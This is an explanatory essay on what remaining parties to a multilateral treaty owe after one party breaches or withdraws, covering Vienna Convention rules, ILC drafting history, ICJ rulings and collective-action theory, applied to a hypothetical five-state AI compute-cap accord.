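# When one party breaks or leaves a multilateral treaty: what the remaining parties still owe, and what this means for an international AI accord

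## What it means to release the remaining parties

A multilateral treaty is a binding agreement among three or more states. Each state accepts its duties partly in exchange for the others' duties, so when one stops performing, the rest have to work out whether they must continue. This question has long come up in arms control, trade and human rights, and it now comes up in proposals for an international accord on artificial intelligence.

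Suppose five states agree on a compute cap, a limit on the number of computing operations anyone under their jurisdiction may use to train an AI system. They also promise to admit one another's inspectors to large data centres and to share research on dangerous models. Two years later, one state either trains a system with three times the permitted computation, or keeps to the cap but notifies the other four in writing that it will leave in six months. No binding accord of this kind appears to be in force, although drafts exist. What do the other four now owe the fifth, and what do they owe each other?

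The four remaining parties also owe duties to one another. Of the ten pairs among the five parties, six exclude the defector, and in those six both states have kept their word. If the defector's conduct releases the four from the cap, each may exceed it, but each also loses the protection of the cap on the other three, which did nothing wrong.

### Breaking a treaty and leaving one

A state can defect from a treaty by breaking it while still a party or by leaving it, and international law treats the two very differently. *Terminating Treaties* (2012), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, distinguishes clauses that let one state end its own obligations, or let all the parties end them together, from the ending of a treaty in response to a breach. A state that leaves under a clause allowing it to do so is using a right and wrongs nobody, however unwelcome its departure.

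To leave a treaty, a state has a senior official, usually the foreign minister, send a short statement to the depositary (the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's official records), giving the date on which its membership will end (Helfer, 2019, *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict at the Interface of International and Domestic Law*). Most treaties call for advance notice, often of six months or a year, and most notices give no reasons. Arms control treaties are unusual in calling for an explanation, but according to Helfer's earlier chapter, they generally let the departing state judge whether its reasons are good enough.

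All five states, including the one leaving, keep the same duties during the notice period and must stay under the cap. The departing state remains responsible for any violation it committed before its exit took effect.

If it had broken the cap instead, the other four would have gained new rights. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that prepared the modern law of treaties, described these rights in the commentary to its 1966 draft articles. An injured party may invoke a serious breach as a ground for suspending its own performance or, in some cases, ending the treaty. It may also take non-forcible reprisals, which can affect the defector's rights under the treaty, and claim reparation. The Commission allowed suspension because a state that is failing to perform a treaty cannot demand that another state perform it.

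None of this helps against a state that gives six months' notice, keeps to the cap until the last day and starts an oversized training run the next day, because that state hasn't broken the accord. The other four have only the options they would have had anyway: they can withdraw too, if the accord gives them that right, jointly decide to end or suspend the accord, or use any clause the drafters wrote for this event. They may also take unfriendly steps that no treaty forbids, such as refusing to sell chips to the departed state. The four are therefore in a stronger legal position against a state that breaks the accord than against one that leaves lawfully, although the oversized system may be just as dangerous in both cases. If drafters want the remaining parties to have a special response to lawful exit, they need to include it in the accord.

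A state that tries to leave a treaty without meeting its conditions for withdrawal remains a party, and if it then stops performing, it is in breach. In August 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. According to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of multilateral treaties (2003), the Secretary-General took the view that withdrawal did not appear possible unless every party agreed to it. Fourteen governments wrote to him about the withdrawal, and all except Kuwait's objected. In 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report to the committee that monitors the covenant, as a party would.

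When a state sends a letter of withdrawal, the remaining parties must first determine whether the exit is valid. If it is, the state has left lawfully and they have no remedy for breach. If it isn't, and the state has repudiated the treaty, they face what the Commission called a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify suspending or terminating the treaty.

A state that gives valid notice of withdrawal may still stay in the treaty. It can revoke the notice at any time before it takes effect, as South Africa did after its High Court ruled in February 2017 that the government's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court was unconstitutional. Some governments also use exit as a bargaining tool. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to press the other members to change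 their behaviour, and later rejoined both. A clause that freed the other four states on the day the notice arrived could therefore destroy an accord that the fifth would have stayed in or rejoined.

Withdrawals from multilateral treaties are uncommon but not extremely rare. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral agreements that states registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of those agreements (3.5 per cent) had lost a party this way, an average of about eight withdrawals per affected treaty. He reads the small percentage as a sign that a few treaties turned out badly and several states left them. The count doesn't show whether the first withdrawal from a treaty led to the later ones. Some withdrawals may also be purely administrative, since certain treaties end a state's membership automatically when it ratifies a newer agreement.

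### Withdrawal, suspension and termination

Withdrawal frees only the state that leaves, so in the example the other four states remain under the cap. Many treaties call withdrawal "denunciation", and the United Nations handbook treats the two as the same legal concept.

Suspension pauses duties under a treaty, but the treaty continues to exist. It can cover all or part of the treaty, and all or only some of the parties. For example, the cap might be suspended for a year and then apply again without anyone negotiating a new accord.

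Termination ends the treaty for every party. After that, no party has to do what the treaty required unless customary international law (rules that bind states through general practice, whether or not they signed anything) imposes the same duty. No customary rule limits the size of AI training runs, so if a compute cap were terminated, only claims over earlier violations would remain.

Withdrawal from a treaty between two states terminates it, because each state owed its duties only to the other. Withdrawal from a multilateral treaty, as Helfer notes, generally leaves it in force for the remaining parties. If the fifth state leaves the five-state accord, the other four form six pairs, and the duties within each pair remain intact.

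Drafters can write a treaty so that withdrawals end it for everyone. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, adopted in 1952, ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties. Some treaties, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, can't enter into force until particular states have joined. Helfer cites a commentary by the jurist Villiger, who assumes that such a treaty would end altogether if one of those states later withdrew. An AI accord could have either feature. If it had five parties and required at least five to stay in force, the first exit would release everybody.

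The International Law Commission took the view that a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless its text says so. Negotiators who wanted that condition could easily have written it in. The Commission also pointed out that if the remaining parties don't want to continue with fewer members, they can agree to terminate the treaty, or each can use its own right to withdraw.

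### Four answers for the other four

When a state breaches or leaves an accord, the accord's drafters or the general law might have the remaining states do any of four things.

1. All four go free. The cap ends, or stops for a time, for everybody, and any state may train what it likes.
2. The four suspend their duties towards the defector only. It loses the inspections, shared research and other benefits they owed it, while the accord runs on among themselves.
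3. The four stay bound. The defector's conduct changes nothing in what they owe each other, and any of them that wants its freedom has to leave by the ordinary route.
4. The four stay bound and act against the defector. They keep the cap and use sanctions, refusals of technology or legal claims to bring it back into line or to shrink what it gains.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, sets default rules that apply when a treaty's drafters have not chosen their own.

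Whether suspension towards the defector alone is workable depends on whether states can perform the treaty's duties separately towards each party. If the same five states had agreed to let each other's airlines land, each loyal state could close its airports to the defector's aircraft and keep them open to the rest, and the loyal states would lose nothing among themselves. A compute cap can't be suspended this way, because a state that exceeds it in a training run exceeds it towards every other party, not only the defector.

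The Commission met the same difficulty with disarmament. A state facing a treaty-breaker that was rearming could not suspend its own limits towards that state alone without violating its duties to everyone else, but if it kept to the limits, it might be unable to protect itself. Such duties are interdependent obligations, meaning that each party accepts them only because all the others perform them too. The Commission therefore let any party to a treaty of this kind suspend it towards every other party after a material breach, without first getting the others' agreement. In the five-state accord, one nervous government could then stop observing the cap while three others were still deciding what to do.

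The example has duties of both sorts, though. Inspections and shared research are owed from state to state, so the four remaining parties can withhold them from the defector and still keep the cap. How much this hurts the defector depends on how much it wanted them. Expulsion has the same weakness. The United Nations handbook quotes the International Cocoa Agreement of 2001, under which the members' council could, by special vote, exclude a member whose breach significantly impaired the agreement's operation. A cocoa producer may well mind being excluded, but expulsion would free a state that wants to train a bigger system than the cap allows to do so.

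If the remaining parties stay bound and act against the defector, they deny it that benefit. This is also the most burdensome course for them, because they forgo the large training runs and pay for the sanctions.

The choice is hard because releasing the remaining parties and keeping them bound can both go badly wrong. If one violation frees everybody, a government that wants the cap gone can destroy the treaty by exceeding the cap, without having to persuade anyone. A remaining party that has grown tired of the cap could also use a small or doubtful violation by another state as an excuse to leave. The Commission took this risk seriously because it had found many cases in which a government had already decided to get out of a treaty and cited the other side's breach mainly as a pretext.

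If nothing releases the complying states, they must stay under the cap while the defector trains past it, and its lead may grow for as long as they wait. The Commission reported that the jurists who gave most weight to the risk to complying states were thinking of the lack of effective international machinery for making states keep their treaties. An injured state that can't count on a court needs a sanction of its own, and the most readily available one is to stop performing its treaty obligations. These jurists tended to state the right to abrogate a treaty after a breach without qualification. Others, who worried that states would use a breach as a pretext for ending a treaty, wanted to limit the right to serious breaches and make it subject to procedural requirements.

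Whether to release the four remaining states from the five-state accord depends largely on what each still gains from the other three's compliance. If each joined mainly because it feared the state that has now defected, the remaining cap protects it very little. If any very large training run is dangerous, no matter who carries it out, restraint by four of the five states is still worth having, and a rule that releases them all after one violation does more harm than the violation did.

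The Commission took a position between the two camps. Its members agreed that a breach, however serious, does not by itself end a treaty, and that a state cannot simply allege a violation and declare the treaty over. They accepted that a material breach gives the other parties a ground for suspension or termination, but a multilateral treaty could end on that ground only if all the other parties agreed. An injured state acting alone could only suspend the treaty, because the other parties also had an interest in it.

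## The default rules of treaty law

The Commission's compromise became, with some changes, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the article on breach. Articles 54 to 58 cover exit and suspension by consent, Article 62 covers changed circumstances, and Articles 65 to 67 set out the procedure. Under Article 42, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only on the treaty's own terms or on the convention's, so the inconvenience of the compute cap is not in itself a legal ground for doing so. If the five states write their own clause on violations, that clause prevails over Article 60.

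### What counts as a material breach

The other parties gain rights under Article 60 only if one party commits a material breach. A party does this if it repudiates the treaty without the right to do so, for instance by declaring that the cap no longer binds it and ignoring the notice period, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

The second test is how important the violated provision is. The wording does not mention the size of the violation, so read literally, it covers a training run one per cent over the cap as easily as a run at three times the cap. An earlier draft was stricter. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist drafting the treaty articles for the International Law Commission, wanted the breach to be so substantial that it amounted to setting the provision aside. His colleague Herbert Briggs still thought the test too loose. According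 to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 692nd meeting* (1963), Briggs objected that almost any breach would be incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. The final text does not require the breach to be substantial.

A provision can be essential to a treaty without being its central one. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) used the word "material" instead of "fundamental" because a secondary clause may be the reason a state joined. Waldock's example was a clause on compulsory arbitration. In the five-state accord, the equivalent would be the inspection clause. A state that stayed under the cap but shut its data centres to inspectors could commit a material breach, since the others may have joined only because they could check compliance.

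### What the other parties may do

Under paragraph 2(a) of Article 60, the other parties may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it, if they all agree; the defector has no vote. They may do this in their relations with the defector alone or among all the parties.

Terminating the treaty only in relation to the defector amounts to expelling that state. Waldock at first saw no need for this power, because his 1963 draft let each party terminate the treaty between itself and the defector. The International Law Commission then reduced that individual right to suspension, and in a later report Waldock asked the Commission to allow collective expulsion. He thought it illogical that the other parties could end the whole treaty but could not remove one state from it. Since the decision has to be unanimous, any one of the four remaining states can block it, including one that depends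 on the defector for chips.

Paragraph 2(b) lets a party specially affected by the breach suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, between itself and the defector, but not terminate it. The United States had argued for a limit like this on who may suspend, because some multilateral treaties operate between pairs of states. It saw no reason for three uninvolved states to suspend the consular convention because one state had denied another's consuls their rights. Waldock was wary of taking such a limit too far, since he did not want to discourage states from showing solidarity with the victim. In the AI example, a state whose inspectors the defector has expelled would be specially affected and could refuse the defector's inspectors in return.

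Paragraph 2(c) contains the Commission's rule for interdependent obligations. Any party except the defector may suspend the treaty between itself and all the other parties if the treaty is of a kind where a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position regarding further performance. The suspending state does not have to be specially affected.

A state relying on paragraph 2(c) may only suspend the treaty, not terminate it or withdraw from it. Under Article 72, the state is released from the suspended obligations only while the suspension lasts, and in the meantime it must avoid acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. A state that had suspended the compute cap could train above it, but would arguably violate this duty if it also removed the monitoring equipment from its data centres. It would need a withdrawal clause or the agreement of the other parties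 to leave the treaty permanently.

Under Article 45, a state loses its rights under Article 60 if it learns of the breach and then agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves as though it had agreed. If the four keep sharing research with the defector for a year after discovering the oversized run, the defector will have a decent argument that they acquiesced.

### How disarmament got into paragraph 2(c)

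The idea behind paragraph 2(c) came from Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor. His *Report on the Law of Treaties* (1957) sorted multilateral treaties by the kind of duty they contain, a scheme Waldock later set out for the International Law Commission. If a state committed a fundamental breach of a treaty under which states exchange benefits, the others could withhold those benefits from it. If the treaty's duties were interdependent, the others could stop performing them altogether, and if the breach amounted to a repudiation, they could treat the treaty as over or any one of them could withdraw. No breach by another state could release a state from the third kind of duty, such as an undertaking to keep to certain standards, because each state owes it whatever the others do.

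Waldock doubted that these categories made much difference under existing law. He also thought that forbidding a state to cut its treaty ties with a persistent violator came close to protecting the violator. He kept one piece of the scheme, a proviso that let any innocent party withdraw if the breach also frustrated the treaty's purpose among the innocent parties. The draft sent to governments did not include this proviso. The members had not wanted one state's breach to endanger the other parties' rights among themselves.

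Canada reopened the matter by proposing that, in every treaty where states promise to refrain from something, any party should be able to suspend the treaty towards all the others without asking them. Sweden suggested that an injured state might be released from the treaty if the violator's participation had been essential to its own decision to join.

In the report that presented these comments to the International Law Commission, Waldock replied that Canada's exception was too wide. He argued that states often ban an act because it harms the international community in general, and that such a ban remains just as desirable among the other states after one breaks it. He thought one breach tends to undermine the whole regime only in special types of treaty, such as those on disarmament.

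Whether paragraph 2(c) applies to a compute cap could depend on why the parties joined. It may not apply at all if they feared large training runs in general, but it could if they feared a rival. Most supporters of such a cap would probably give both reasons, so lawyers could argue either way. The drafters could settle the point with one sentence in the accord stating whether its duties are interdependent.

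Waldock's revised text would have let any party suspend the treaty or withdraw from it. The International Law Commission's 1966 draft kept suspension but dropped withdrawal, and it replaced the test of frustrated purpose with the test of radically changed positions. That draft let any other party suspend the treaty, whereas the 1969 convention lets it "invoke the breach as a ground for suspending", the same wording that applies to a specially affected party. A state that invokes a ground must follow the notice procedure.

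### Duties that survive a breach

Paragraph 5 of Article 60 makes an exception for provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially bans on reprisals against the people those treaties protect. If one army kills its prisoners, the other may not invoke Article 60 to stop protecting the prisoners it holds. The 1966 draft did not include this paragraph, which Switzerland proposed at the conference that adopted the convention.

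Under the older law of war, the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare applied only if every belligerent was a party. If one non-party joined the war, the convention stopped binding all the others, even ratifying states that were fighting each other. In the First World War, several belligerents, including Serbia, had not ratified. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war dropped this condition, so it still bound its parties among themselves when a non-party was fighting. Manfred Lachs, a member of the International Law Commission, told his colleagues in 1963 that the Nuremberg Tribunal had gone further. By his account, it found that both conventions had become part of general international law by 1939, and it rejected the objection that Germany owed nothing under the 1929 convention to enemies that had never joined it.

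France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others attached reservations to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. They accepted the ban only towards fellow parties, and declared that it would cease to bind them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, ignored it. For these states, the ban on using gas became a ban on using it first. Many of them withdrew their reservations after later treaties outlawed the weapons themselves.

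The Hague clause released everybody at once, whereas the gas reservations released a state only towards the offender's side. The gas reservations work because an army uses gas against a particular enemy. A training run has no such target, so drafters could not copy these reservations for a compute cap. Paragraph 5 probably doesn't help to preserve the cap either. The cap might keep a great many people safe, but it limits states' technology, and its drafters would struggle to present it as a humanitarian protection like those in the Geneva Conventions.

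### Leaving lawfully

Under Article 54, a party may withdraw, or the parties may end the treaty, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of every party, including one that is about to leave. During the fifth state's notice period, the other four therefore cannot end the accord by consent unless the fifth agrees. After a material breach by the fifth, they can, because Article 60 does not require the defector's consent.

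If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may leave. A state can overcome this presumption by showing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Most members of the International Law Commission opposed inferring a right to leave from the nature of a treaty alone, and their draft included only the test of intention. The final convention included both tests.

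Negotiators sometimes leave out an exit clause because they can't agree on it. At a United Nations conference on the law of the sea, delegates voted 32 to 12, with 23 abstentions, to reject an exit clause for conventions that codified existing law. Some thought exit was inconsistent with such conventions, while others believed that states could leave even without a clause. An AI accord that left the point open would invite the same dispute. A state that wanted to leave could point to the withdrawal clauses that are standard in arms control treaties, and the others could reply that the drafters knew about those clauses and chose not to include one.

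Article 55 adopts the Commission's view that, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a treaty does not end just because the number of parties falls below the number needed for its entry into force.

The rules for suspension by agreement are similar. Article 57 allows suspension where the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent, so a state can't suspend its own duties just by announcing it. Ukraine claimed in 2025 to suspend the mine ban treaty, which has no suspension clause. Article 58 lets two or more parties suspend provisions between themselves, provided the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties' rights and duties are unaffected, and the suspension does not undermine the treaty's object. Two of the four remaining states could perhaps use this rule to stop inspecting each other, but they could not lift the cap between themselves, because a giant training run by either would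 also affect the other two.

Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 ends the duties between the departing state and each of the other parties, but it does not affect claims that arose earlier.

### Changed circumstances

A remaining party might argue under Article 62 that the accord it joined no longer exists in any meaningful sense once its main rival has left. The article's conditions are hard to meet. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state that caused the change by its own breach cannot invoke the article. A state that meets these conditions may withdraw or take the milder step of suspending the treaty's operation.

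The fifth state's departure probably fails the first condition, because drafters who include a withdrawal clause have foreseen withdrawal. The third condition is also hard to meet, since the cap is the same number of operations after the exit as before. Observing the cap has become riskier, but a state would have to persuade the others that this alters the extent of its obligation. Governments do make arguments of this kind. When NATO states suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023, after Russia had left it, the United States referred to fundamentally altered circumstances.

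The International Law Commission deliberately made the conditions strict. International circumstances are always changing, and with no court that all states must obey, any government could otherwise claim that the latest change had released it from the treaty.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

A state that wants to suspend or end a treaty under these rules must notify the other parties in writing of the step it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If no party objects, it may carry out the step by sending the others a formal instrument, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister.

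The alleged violator is one of the parties that may object, and it presumably will. Article 65 then requires the parties to seek a solution through the peaceful means in the United Nations Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If twelve months pass without a solution, any party to the dispute may ask the United Nations Secretary-General to start a conciliation. The conciliators have a further year to report, so the remaining parties could wait over two years for a report that is not binding. Only a dispute over peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override, can go to the International Court of Justice on one side's application.

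The exception for special urgency only shortens the three-month period. The convention does not define urgency or designate anyone to rule on it, and an objection still leads to negotiation. While the articles were still in draft, Sweden asked whether the procedure would be fast enough to deal with a breach. That question matters more when the defector may be a few months from finishing a dangerous system.

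Article 65 also allows a state that gave no notice to give it later, in reply to another party that demands performance or alleges a violation. This weakens the whole scheme, because in practice a government can stop performing first and present its legal case only when another party complains. If that case is bad, the government has itself committed a breach.

Each government therefore judges for itself, in the first instance, whether a breach has occurred, and its judgment does not bind the others. Britain wanted independent adjudication before any state could act on an alleged breach. Briggs would have allowed a suspension only while a court considered the matter. His colleague Mustafa Yasseen replied, in the International Law Commission's 1963 debate, that most states would not accept a court's jurisdiction in advance, and that the law would not develop if its drafters waited for them.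 His point about jurisdiction holds today for China, Russia and the United States, none of which accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Unless an AI accord names a tribunal, any of the three could defect and keep the dispute out of court.

### Three rulings of the International Court of Justice

The court first dealt with Article 60 in 1971, before the convention was in force. South Africa had governed Namibia under a mandate from the League of Nations, and in 1966 the United Nations General Assembly declared the mandate over because South Africa had not fulfilled its obligations. In its advisory opinion, the court treated the mandate as a kind of treaty and upheld the termination. It said the convention's rules on breach in many respects codified existing custom. It also held that a right to terminate for breach exists even if a treaty does not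 mention it, except for provisions that protect the human person. Only eight years earlier, Briggs had told his colleagues that nearly all of the draft article was theory, with no basis in state practice or tribunal decisions.

The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case of 1997 concerned a 1977 treaty under which Hungary and Czechoslovakia were to build dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers. Czechoslovakia started building a substitute on its own territory, and in May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty, with six days' notice. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. The court held that Hungary had no right to stop work, that Czechoslovakia had no right to divert the Danube, and that neither these breaches nor Hungary's notice had ended the treaty.

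Hungary's claim about breach failed largely on timing. The court held that building the diversion works did not violate the treaty and that only putting them into operation did, so there was no breach yet when Hungary gave notice of termination in May. By the same reasoning, a state under a compute cap could build a data centre far larger than any permitted run requires without violating the cap until it started a prohibited run. If the remaining parties suspended the treaty before then, they would be acting too early. Drafters can avoid this problem by making the preparations themselves a violation.

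Hungary also argued that circumstances had changed, citing the end of communist rule, the project's worse economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The court replied that states may use this plea only in exceptional cases. It added that a breach of another treaty, or of general international law, may justify countermeasures but not termination of the treaty at hand.

In 2011 the court decided a case between Macedonia and Greece. Greece had promised in 1995 not to object to its neighbour joining international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", but in 2008 it objected to the country joining NATO. Greece argued, among other things, that Macedonia had broken the agreement first. The court found one such breach, the use of a banned symbol, which had ended in 2004. It held that the breach was not material and that Greece had not shown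 its objection four years later was a response to it. Judges evidently consider how serious a violation was, even if a literal reading of Article 60 might not require it. A state that has other reasons for wanting to be free of a treaty will also find it harder to present its conduct as a response to a breach.

None of the three cases tested paragraph 2(c). The two later cases concerned bilateral treaties, and nobody in the Namibia proceedings was trying to suspend a disarmament duty.

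### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that an injured state may commit against a wrongdoer to make it comply. The Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may immediately take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force, should be reversible as far as possible, and must end once the wrongdoer complies. In the Danube case, the court held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was not a lawful countermeasure because taking control of a shared river was disproportionate.

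Suspension under Article 60 temporarily changes what the treaty requires, whereas a countermeasure leaves the duty in place and excuses the failure to perform it. In *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties*, Fitzmaurice (1959) distinguished justified non-performance, after which performance is meant to resume, from termination, which ends the treaty. Countermeasures are also broader than suspension under Article 60, because the breach need not be material and the injured state may respond under a different treaty, for example by freezing a trade concession it owes the defector.

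Countermeasures would not justify exceeding the cap, because they excuse a wrong only towards the state that committed the first wrong, and exceeding the cap would also wrong the other three remaining parties. They suit states that intend to keep the accord and put pressure on the defector from within it. All four remaining parties could probably take them, because the 2001 articles, in wording borrowed from paragraph 2(c), count every party as injured by the breach of an interdependent obligation.

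### Which states the convention binds

More than 110 states have joined the Vienna Convention, including China, Russia, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. India and France have not joined, and France cast the only vote against the text in 1969. An accord among the leading AI states would almost certainly include at least one government outside the convention.

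Customary law fills much of the gap, since the International Court of Justice has treated the rules on breach and on changed circumstances as largely customary, and the United States government accepts that many of the convention's provisions reflect custom. The convention's procedural rules are less clearly customary. In the Danube case both sides agreed that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflect custom, and the court spoke of procedural principles based on good faith. A duty to give notice and reasons therefore probably binds every state. It is doubtful that the exact three-month period does, and the conciliation procedure can hardly bind a state that never agreed to it. China and Russia made reservations to Article 66, which contains that procedure, when they joined the convention. Article 60(2)(c) is untested as custom, so an accord that relies on it should repeat it in its own text.

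### The five states after a breach and after an exit

Suppose the fifth state trains a system at three times the cap. That is a material breach, because the cap is essential to the accord. If the other four all agree, they may expel the fifth state, suspend the cap for everyone or end the accord. Even without unanimous agreement, a specially affected state can suspend the accord between itself and the fifth state, and each of the four can probably take proportionate countermeasures straight away. If the cap's duties are interdependent, any of them can also invoke paragraph 2(c) and propose to suspend the cap for itself.

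That last state must give notice and then wait three months, unless it claims special urgency. The fifth state will deny the breach or say it was not material, and no court will settle the matter unless both sides accept its jurisdiction. Meanwhile, the cap still applies among the four. If one of them lawfully suspends the treaty, the other three must still observe the cap toward each other until they suspend it too, and each must justify its own suspension.

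Now suppose the fifth state has kept to the cap and gives six months' notice under the accord's exit clause. No state has breached the accord, so neither Article 60 nor countermeasures are available. Once the notice expires, the accord remains in force among the other four, who can end it if they all agree. If only one of them wants to be released, it could invoke Article 62, but would probably fail, or it could also give six months' notice.

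If a remaining state gives notice only after the fifth state has left, it will be bound by the cap for six months after its rival is free of it. If it gives notice the day after the fifth state does, the gap shrinks to a day. Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice before the notice takes effect, so a cautious government loses little in law by giving notice as soon as any other state does.

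## How the number of parties changes the incentive to stay

Treaty law settles what the four remaining states may do after a defection, but what each will want to do depends on how much it still gains from the accord. Political scientists and economists usually start by assuming that a government joins a treaty when it expects a net benefit and leaves when it no longer does.

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats treaties and organisations as arrangements that states design to advance their own goals. The rules therefore have to be "incentive compatible". For example, if members must punish violators themselves, the arrangement lasts only if they have a reason to do so. A state may lose from its membership in some years and still stay, as long as it expects to gain over the long run.

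Other scholars think this leaves out too much. Constructivists stress that institutions spread norms about how states should behave, and realists hold that institutions mostly reflect the power of the strongest states. Koremenos and her co-authors grant part of each objection but doubt that governments would fight so hard over how institutions are designed if the design made no difference.

### Why large groups find it harder to punish

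The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when every member of a group enjoys a benefit whether or not it contributes, each is tempted to let the others provide it. The temptation is stronger when one member's contribution matters less. In what Olson called a privileged group, one member gains enough from the benefit to provide it alone, so the group needs no treaty. In an intermediate group, several members must contribute, but they are few enough to notice and react to one another. In a large group, no single contribution makes a visible difference, so nobody reacts when one member stops.

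A compute cap has this problem because the remaining parties can't withhold its main benefit from a defector. If fewer dangerous training runs make the world safer, the defector is safer too.

In the 1980s, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane explained why punishment is harder when there are many parties. The members may not be able to tell who defected. If they can, they may have no way of hurting the defector without hurting everyone else, and each would prefer to leave the punishing to somebody else. Kenneth Oye proposed breaking a large group's dealings into pairs, so that each state responds only to its own partner. This can work for trade but, as Koremenos and colleagues point out, not where success requires everyone to act together.

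The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* describes this difference as one between club reciprocity and collective reciprocity. Under club reciprocity, members punish a defector by denying it something that only members receive, such as access to their markets. Under collective reciprocity, they can punish it only by ceasing to provide the shared benefit, which also hurts the members themselves. In the five-state accord, inspections and shared research could support club reciprocity, but the cap allows only collective reciprocity.

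The paper also compares the emissions of states that took on targets under climate treaties with a weighted average of states that did not. By this measure, neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement, which both rely on collective reciprocity, had a distinguishable effect on emissions. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 did have one, and participants' emissions of the refrigerant gases it covers fell sharply. The amendment added these gases to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can restrict trade with outsiders. This contrast fits the paper's argument, but replacing a refrigerant is also much easier than replacing coal and oil, so treaty design may not explain all of it.

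Collective punishment also damages relations among the states that complied. George Downs and David Rocke gave the example of a three-state treaty in which two states have to suspend cooperation with each other to punish the third. They saw this as a reason to be cautious about admitting a state that may be unable to comply.

Koremenos and colleagues turned arguments like these into conjectures about how states design institutions. They expected states to restrict membership where the temptation to cheat is strong, and to hand more tasks to a central body as the number of members grows. This is partly because monitoring one another in pairs soon becomes unmanageable, since five states form 10 pairs and twenty form 190. The International Coffee Organization, for example, gathered importers' reports of what each exporter had shipped, so its members did not have to collect them separately.

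They also expected each state to have less control over decisions in a larger group, and states that contribute more to demand a greater say. An agreement among more states would cover more issues, since their interests are more varied and give them more to trade. Its terms would be less flexible, because renegotiation takes longer with forty governments than with seven. However, the number of parties may have little effect on whether states include withdrawal clauses or how they word them.

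The evidence for these conjectures is thin. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) collected the results of eight case studies. Two supported the link between the number of parties and a central body, and one supported the link between the number of parties and rigid terms. One found weak support for the idea that bigger contributors get more control, and another contradicted the expectation that each state's control shrinks in a larger group. None tested whether larger groups cover more issues.

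The conjecture about restricting membership had the least support, because all three studies that examined it contradicted it. States rarely expel one another from institutions, and excluding the offender sometimes defeats the purpose of the agreement. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, a treaty without Germany is no use to the Dutch. A compute cap would likewise be no use if it left out the state most likely to exceed it.

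Snidal argued in 1991 that more parties can also make cooperation easier. Two rivals may refuse a bargain that benefits both, because each worries that the other will gain more and use the advantage later. When there are only two states, any relative gain for one is a relative loss for the other. Among many states, one that gains less than one partner may gain more than another, so the worry matters less. This may help a large accord, but only if each state compares itself with all the others. If the two leading AI powers mostly compare themselves with each other, adding eighteen smaller parties won't reassure either of them.

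### A model with equal states

Suppose that N identical states are considering the cap. Each state that restrains itself loses c every year in training runs it gives up, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit b in safety. Suppose also that b < c < Nb. No state would restrain itself alone, because b is less than c, but all of them gain if they all do it, because Nb is more than c.

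If everyone complies, each state gets Nb − c a year. A state that defects saves c but loses the benefit of its own restraint, so it gets (N − 1)b a year while the others keep complying. If the others respond by ending the cap for good, the defector gets (N − 1)b for one year and nothing afterwards.

Whether that prospect deters a government depends on its patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the value a government places today on one unit of benefit a year from now. With a δ of 0.9, it counts next year's benefit at 90 per cent of this year's. Complying for ever is then worth (Nb − c)/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth (N − 1)b. Complying is at least as good if

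δ ≥ (c − b)/((N − 1)b).

The table shows the results for b = 3 and c = 10.

| Parties | Yearly gain of each if all comply | Yearly gain of a leaver if the others continue | Yearly gain of each remaining party if they continue | Lowest δ at which ending the cap for good would deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | −1 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 20 | 27 | 17 | 0.26 |

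A government needs less patience to comply as the number of parties grows, assuming the others really would let the treaty collapse if one party broke it. A member of a ten-state accord would lose a lot in a collapse, so even a fairly impatient government would comply to prevent one.

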